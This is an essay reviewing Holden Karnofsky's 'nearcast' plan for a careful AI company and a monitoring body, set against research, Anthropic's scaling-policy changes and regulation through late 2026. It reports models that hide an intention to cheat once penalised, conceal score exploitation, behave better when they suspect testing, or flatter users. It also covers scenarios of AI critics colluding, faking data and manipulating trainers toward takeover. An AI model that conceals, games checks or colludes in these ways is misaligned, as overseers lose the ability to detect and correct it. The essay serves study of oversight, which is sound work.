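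Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found something similar with written reasoning, which is easier to read than a network's internal activity. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model that was learning to program. GPT-4o caught 95% of a set of systematic cheats when it could read the model's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions. They then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and the model learned to hide the intention while continuing to cheat. The result supports Karnofsky's advice, although it concerns written reasoning rather than internal activity.

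Developers have begun to read models' internal states in tests. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in its scoring system and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using the model's internals, its training data and its behaviour. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the experiment is stronger evidence for the value of deep access in general than for that of reading internal states alone.

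Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers identified internal patterns associated with the model suspecting that it was being tested, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on that suspicion. An ordinary behavioural test would have missed this. Karnofsky had guessed that progress in reading models' internals would fall between decisive success and none at all, and this result fits his guess well.

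### AI systems that check one another

People will struggle to supervise systems that can do and see things they can't. Karnofsky's main answer was AI checks and balances, in which some AI systems look for faults in others. An AI that resembles the one it is watching may spot opportunities for deceit that people would miss, even if it is no more capable overall.

If one AI accuses another of lying, a person still has to decide which to believe. This is easy when the claim can be checked independently, for example by testing whether an input makes a model misbehave or by running the Riemann proof through the Lean checkers. Without such a check, the person may believe the more persuasive AI whether or not it is right. Karnofsky noted that if arguments between AI systems did overwhelm people, this would at least be good evidence of a serious problem.

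The other danger is collusion. If an AI proposed a plan that would end human control, an AI critic might notice but stay silent because it expected the AI systems that took over to reward it. The two could collude without communicating if they already wanted the same outcome. Karnofsky thought the risk depended heavily on whether an AI's goals refer to itself. An AI that wants to control paperclips personally gains nothing if a different AI controls them, but one that wants the world to contain many paperclips might accept being shut down to help a successor make them.

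His remedy is variety. Magma could penalise some critics more for false alarms and others more for missed faults, give them different information, and include weaker models that it has more reason to trust. Lifland and his co-author also suggested making critics compete for a fixed reward. If critic $i$ finds $n_i$ flaws, it receives

$$r_i=\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

If two critics each report one trivial flaw, each receives half the reward, the same as if each had reported ten. But either could raise its share to two-thirds by reporting one more, so an agreement to underreport is unstable, like a price-fixing cartel. This helps only if each critic mainly pursues its own reward, and it does little if the critics share a larger goal.

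AI models are already used to review other models. GPT-4o successfully reviewed a stronger model, which is encouraging for Karnofsky's idea that a trusted, weaker system can supervise a more capable one. Anthropic also used an automated auditor on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither case is much evidence about collusion, since GPT-4o had nothing to gain by staying silent.

### How repairs could teach concealment

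In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (January 2023), Karnofsky described what might happen if companies used only the simplest of these measures. In his scenario, customer service systems give false information, offer dangerous advice or refuse to answer reasonable questions. Their developers deliberately provoke this behaviour so they can penalise it, and it becomes rarer. Later, AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Some fake data to make a new algorithm look good, some steal money when told to earn it, and some manipulate the people training them. The companies respond in the same way, and recorded incidents fall steeply.

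The timing of punishment partly determines what the systems learn. If Magma discovers a theft months later and penalises it, training favours an AI that considers whether anyone will ever find out. Such an AI might stop stealing small sums and look for thefts that people could never uncover or reverse, and one way to ensure that would be to take power from them. Careful investigation of past misconduct could therefore encourage the long-term planning that Magma most fears, unless it also leads the company to change its methods.

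Several early steps in the story have happened. Karnofsky took the customer service faults from behaviour already seen by 2023. AI already does a large share of the work at leading laboratories. Models have cheated on programming tasks to get higher scores, which is close to faking data. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and blamed this partly on giving too much weight to users' immediate approval. Such flattery is a mild form of the manipulation in the story, where AI systems also try to persuade people not to shut them off.

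There is clearer evidence that AI models have the ability to commit theft than that they have a motive. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model can build working attacks on a web browser, but the model did so because researchers asked it to. In OpenAI's experiment, punishment led the model to hide its intentions within a single course of training. The model did not need long-term plans or a wish for power to do this, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that it leads to takeover.

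### The odds of success

Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%. He thought AI systems were reasonably likely, but not certain, to play the training game. If they rarely do, ordinary testing and correction may be enough. If they quickly become far more capable than their supervisors, almost nothing on his list will work. Between these cases, much depends on checks and balances and on how cautious companies are. He was still this uncertain in *Success without dignity* (2023), where he called it plausible that aligning roughly human-level AI is easy and also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard".

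Lifland put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at 25%, and his co-author put it at 56%. They disagreed partly about what success requires. Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI that shares human values well enough for people to entrust it with the future. His co-author assumed that an AI that does what its users intend would be enough, and gave Magma a 10–60% chance of getting one without months of special work. Lifland also thought that losing half the talent working on AI risk would reduce the chance of success by a relative 3% or so, while his co-author put the reduction at 0.4%.

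Both estimates assume the nearcast scenario, in which Magma has at least six months to work on safety. Lifland said he might be much more pessimistic without that time. Leading companies' publicly visible leads have since shrunk to weeks, so his 25% now looks generous for a company acting alone, unless alignment has turned out to be easier than he expected. Experiments so far give mixed evidence on this. Researchers can often detect cheating, but training against it can make it harder to detect.

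Christiano, whose ideas shaped much of the plan, sounded more alarmed in November 2026. *Forbes Australia* quoted him at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He feared that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and that they are learning to game the scoring. A "high risk" could still fall within Karnofsky's range of 10% to 90%, but that range was conditional, while Christiano's warning covers the three years to late 2029.

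## The plan for deployment and outside monitoring, and what followed

Aligning its own AI isn't enough for Magma, because a less careful company could still deploy a dangerous one. Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis* (2022) examines what he called the "deployment problem", the question of when to build and release potentially dangerous AI. A developer has to answer it without knowing exactly how safe its AI is or how close its competitors are.

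Magma has to weigh action risk, the danger that its own AI causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the danger that a less careful developer's AI causes one because Magma held back.

A simple model shows how the two trade off. Let $q$ be the chance that other developers cause a catastrophe if Magma does nothing. Suppose that deploying Magma's AI would reduce that chance by a fraction $r$, for example by finding security holes before a hostile AI does. If Magma's AI has a chance $a$ of causing a catastrophe itself, deploying it lowers the total risk when

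$$a < \frac{rq}{1-(1-r)q}.$$

If Magma puts $q$ at 40% and expects to halve it, it should deploy an AI with up to a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. If $q$ is really 10%, the limit is about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company that thinks poorly of its competitors could persuade itself to take a very large risk. Karnofsky saw this problem. He could imagine that Magma should knowingly take a significant risk of this kind, but only as a last resort, because any developer will be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

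### What Magma and IAIA would do

Karnofsky added a monitoring body to the scenario, which he called IAIA after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be a private nonprofit that companies voluntarily give access to, or an agency backed by a treaty. Its main asset is its reputation. It employs the best experts, and governments follow its advice by default because the advice is usually good.

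Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA both have good intentions and achieve good results, and that each believes this of the other. He admitted that this assumption was optimistic. Without that trust, Magma would have to rely on what it can do alone, and IAIA might end up working against it.

In the first of his three phases, no AI is yet both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma spends most of its effort on alignment. It also tightens its security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) and to contain an AI that may be misaligned. It publishes evidence about how dangerous AI is and which safety methods work. It also looks for deals with competitors, from sharing research to merging, since a competitor that owns part of Magma has less reason to race against it. Karnofsky expected such deals to become easier once everyone could see who was ahead,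 but that has not become clear because the leading companies keep overtaking one another.

Meanwhile, IAIA tracks how close each major project is to dangerous AI and how well its developer tests it. If IAIA is a nonprofit, it could endorse careful companies, which sellers of computing power might then favour. If it is a regulator, it could penalise careless companies or shut them down.

Both have to be selective about what they share. Magma might tell everyone about a security hole that a misaligned AI could exploit, since the world is safer if even a reckless developer fixes it. It would keep its weights secret. Much of what it knows falls between these two cases. Evidence that an AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful, so sharing it could attract imitators. Karnofsky would share this kind of information only with cautious developers, but he left open how to decide which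 developers are cautious.

The second phase begins when Magma has an AI that is both transformative and aligned, while other developers remain a threat. Magma uses its AI to patch software, watch for signs of misaligned systems and improve alignment methods. It also sells AI services widely, so that a rogue system would have to compete with them for money and influence. IAIA can raise its standards to match the best methods available, for instance by requiring any system above a certain capability level to do as well in alignment tests as it would if Magma had trained it. Magma keeps making its AI more capable, because the plan works only if the safest systems remain the strongest. The scenario's 6 to 24 months cover only the time before anyone else can deploy something comparable, so this phase could last much longer.

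The plan could also fail. Alignment methods might stop working on stronger systems, or reckless developers might outspend careful ones. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage in a world full of safe ones. In that case, Karnofsky thought IAIA might have to ask governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. Whoever asked would need to know those governments well, or the governments might rush to deploy AI before their rivals.

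By the third phase, the risk from misaligned AI is low everywhere, and the main danger is that people will use obedient AI to seize power. Karnofsky suggested that if several groups were trying to dominate the world, Magma might support the most beneficial coalition while IAIA tried to broker a compromise. This gives a private company remarkable influence over who governs, which is acceptable, if at all, only because he has stipulated that Magma is good.

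### If nobody behaves so well

Karnofsky didn't think survival depended on such good institutions. *Success without dignity* (2023) considers a future in which the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Even in that future, he gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

This was partly because aligning AI of roughly human ability might be easy. Models learn human concepts from text, including the concept of doing what a supervisor hopes for, and a little more training might make them act on it. Companies also have commercial reasons to test their models hard and have them check one another. If these basic measures worked, aligned systems could soon greatly outnumber misaligned ones. They might then find an inexpensive alignment method that works on stronger AI, demonstrate the danger convincingly enough to persuade governments, or make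 software so secure that even a very capable AI can't break out.

He granted several objections:

- AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, leaving little time to use the safer systems.
- It may be hard to build even human-level AI without giving it ambitious aims of its own, as the alignment researcher Nate Soares had argued to him.
- A small number of misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe however many aligned ones opposed them.

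Karnofsky thought each objection was plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. But if each of the three had a 40% chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be $1-0.6^3$, or about 78%. His claim still holds, because it required only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster and none of the objections makes disaster certain. One of his reasons for hope has weakened, though. He thought it favourable that the models of early 2023 had received very little reinforcement learning, and correctly guessed that this would change for the worse.

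A reader replied that inventors of powerful technologies have rarely shown much foresight about them, so it seems unwise to assume good luck by default. Karnofsky agreed that society would handle AI badly, but he compared its precautions to a mosquito net full of holes, which may still keep someone from catching malaria.

### From a playbook to if-then commitments

Karnofsky set out what people could do in the meantime in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023). He preferred "playbook" to "plan" because he thought many measures could each improve the odds, while "plan" suggests that everything depends on following it. Its four parts are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Alignment research and information security are Magma's priorities, and monitoring is IAIA's job.

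On standards, he worked with METR in 2023 to promote what he later called if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives their general form. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a chemical weapon until it has strong protection against misuse.

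People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky argued that such an agreement could win much broader support than an immediate pause, and could lead to regulation. He also wanted an escape clause that would let a careful company stop complying if a careless one was about to overtake it.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if its models reached the next level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

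### The commitment Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. Karnofsky, who had joined the company a year earlier and is married to its president, led the work and had been pushing for the change since February 2025. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

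Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies finished only after stronger models had come out. The company turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, this did little to persuade governments or competitors to act.

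Karnofsky thought the policy had worked well when it set a hard but achievable goal, such as making it difficult to trick a model into helping with biological weapons. The next level seemed to require protecting the weights from the most capable governments, which he thought impossible within two years unless Anthropic all but stopped developing AI. Declaring that a model had reached that level would therefore have greatly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models had not reached it, although he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgments so far.

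He also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good, because some competitors would see it as an opportunity and the public would think the company was raising a false alarm.

Critics on the forum LessWrong accused Anthropic of breaking its word. One said Anthropic employees had told that critic more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to abandon it. Another said people had chosen careers because of the policy. Others questioned whether Karnofsky had been consistent, since he wrote in his 2024 paper that developers will delay "if needed". One critic wrote that a developer stops being cautious when it races to keep up with incautious competitors.

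Karnofsky replied that he had never expected these policies to produce a long voluntary pause and had always described regulation as the goal. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

Karnofsky's writings mostly support him, and the 2024 paper discusses the escape clause at some length. The case for Anthropic is weaker, because its own *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the old commitment as one made "without regard to" what other developers did. The escape clause METR proposed in 2023 would also have required a company that used it to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic changed its policy before it had to make such an admission. Karnofsky doubted that an admission like this would have alarmed anyone, but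 no company has made one.

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, on which it grades itself, and Risk Reports every three to six months. Karnofsky compared this to a runner who does better by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. The evidence so far is modest but favourable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method of getting past its own safeguards that would match everything outside testers had found, and that it finished in October 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models, lists ways its argument could be wrong, and includes a review by Claude.

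Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1 makes clear that the company is still free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, ask for outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 took effect in July.

Version 3.1 also clarified the threshold closest to Karnofsky's scenario. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be

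$$(3\times 3)^2 = 81\text{-fold}.$$

This is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), another plan written for a careful company called Magma, is more favourable to a lone pause. Magma would develop AI quickly until AI substantially speeds up AI research, then put most of its effort into safety. It would aim to hand safety work over to trustworthy AI or to secure a long, coordinated pause. If it could do neither, it might give up its place at the frontier and use its remaining influence to warn others. Karnofsky doesn't rule this out, but he doesn't want a company to promise it in advance.

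### What exists in place of IAIA

Several organisations now do parts of IAIA's work. METR comes closest to the nonprofit version, since it assesses companies from the inside with their permission, but the companies decide what it may publish. Britain and the United States set up government institutes in 2023 to test advanced models, but without the power to block a release.

Leading American companies made voluntary commitments to the government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors may be a real check, but the companies will choose and pay them.

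American states have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027. In Illinois, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, large developers will also need annual independent audits from 2028. These laws make companies more open, but developers still largely decide what their frameworks require. Anthropic could drop its central promise and still have a framework to publish. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

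The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a systemic risk. That would take the model off the European market, but it wouldn't stop a company in California or China from training another. No existing body has the authority that Karnofsky imagined for the strongest version of IAIA.

Some American politicians want to create one. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a federal department to police the industry. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties. Both were still proposals in early December.

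The companies' own proposals have met with suspicion. When Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

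### A wait set by law

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more definite way to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI, by making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

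Ninety days is about half of the shortest delay in Karnofsky's scenario and an eighth of the longest. But Magma can delay only once, and only if it is far enough ahead. A wait required by law would apply to every company the law covered and would restart with each much stronger model, so no company would need a lead in order to wait.

It would also matter more as research speeds up. Suppose that a company needs $T$ months to develop each generation of models and then has to wait $w$ months before starting the next. It can produce

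$$\frac{12}{T+w}$$

generations a year. With a three-month wait, a company that takes six months per generation slows from 2 a year to 1.3. If AI cut the development time to one month, the same wait would slow it from 12 a year to 3. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

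In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Whether this proves him wrong depends on what counts as significant. At the usual pace, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, a noticeable loss when the leaders are only a few points apart. But Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning. Pausing releases also doesn't reduce the danger from models used inside the company, where Anthropic thinks sabotage by a misaligned AI is most likely to matter in the near term. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, so investors didn't seem worried.

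### Whether a regulator was premature

In 2022, Karnofsky thought that work towards something like IAIA should arguably have begun already, but that pushing for an actual regulator would be a mistake. He wanted people first to work out how to monitor AI projects and tell whether a system is dangerous, and to train experts whom both companies and governments would trust.

Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds supports Karnofsky's view. If a company with full access to its own models couldn't tell whether they had crossed a threshold, a regulator founded in 2022 would have struggled to justify stopping anyone.

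The argument against Karnofsky is about timing. By his own account, the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak in late 2023, about a year after he wrote. A critic on LessWrong recalls a debate around that time over how to approach regulation. The critic estimates that AI safety groups then moved about 60% of their talent and funding into testing models and designing commitments, and argues that they should have been asking governments to slow AI down directly. Another reader thought the 60% figure was too high. Karnofsky answered that he had seen even less political interest in an immediate slowdown than in conditional rules.

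Nobody can know how 2023 would have gone otherwise, but the bills of autumn 2026 suggest political interest can return quickly. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a state bill with "speed limits" for AI, introduced around the time of Amodei's essay. Karnofsky's advice was reasonable for 2022, when there was little for a regulator to enforce. Its weakness was that it tied timing to research progress, while the chance to pass laws depended on politics and came before the research was ready.
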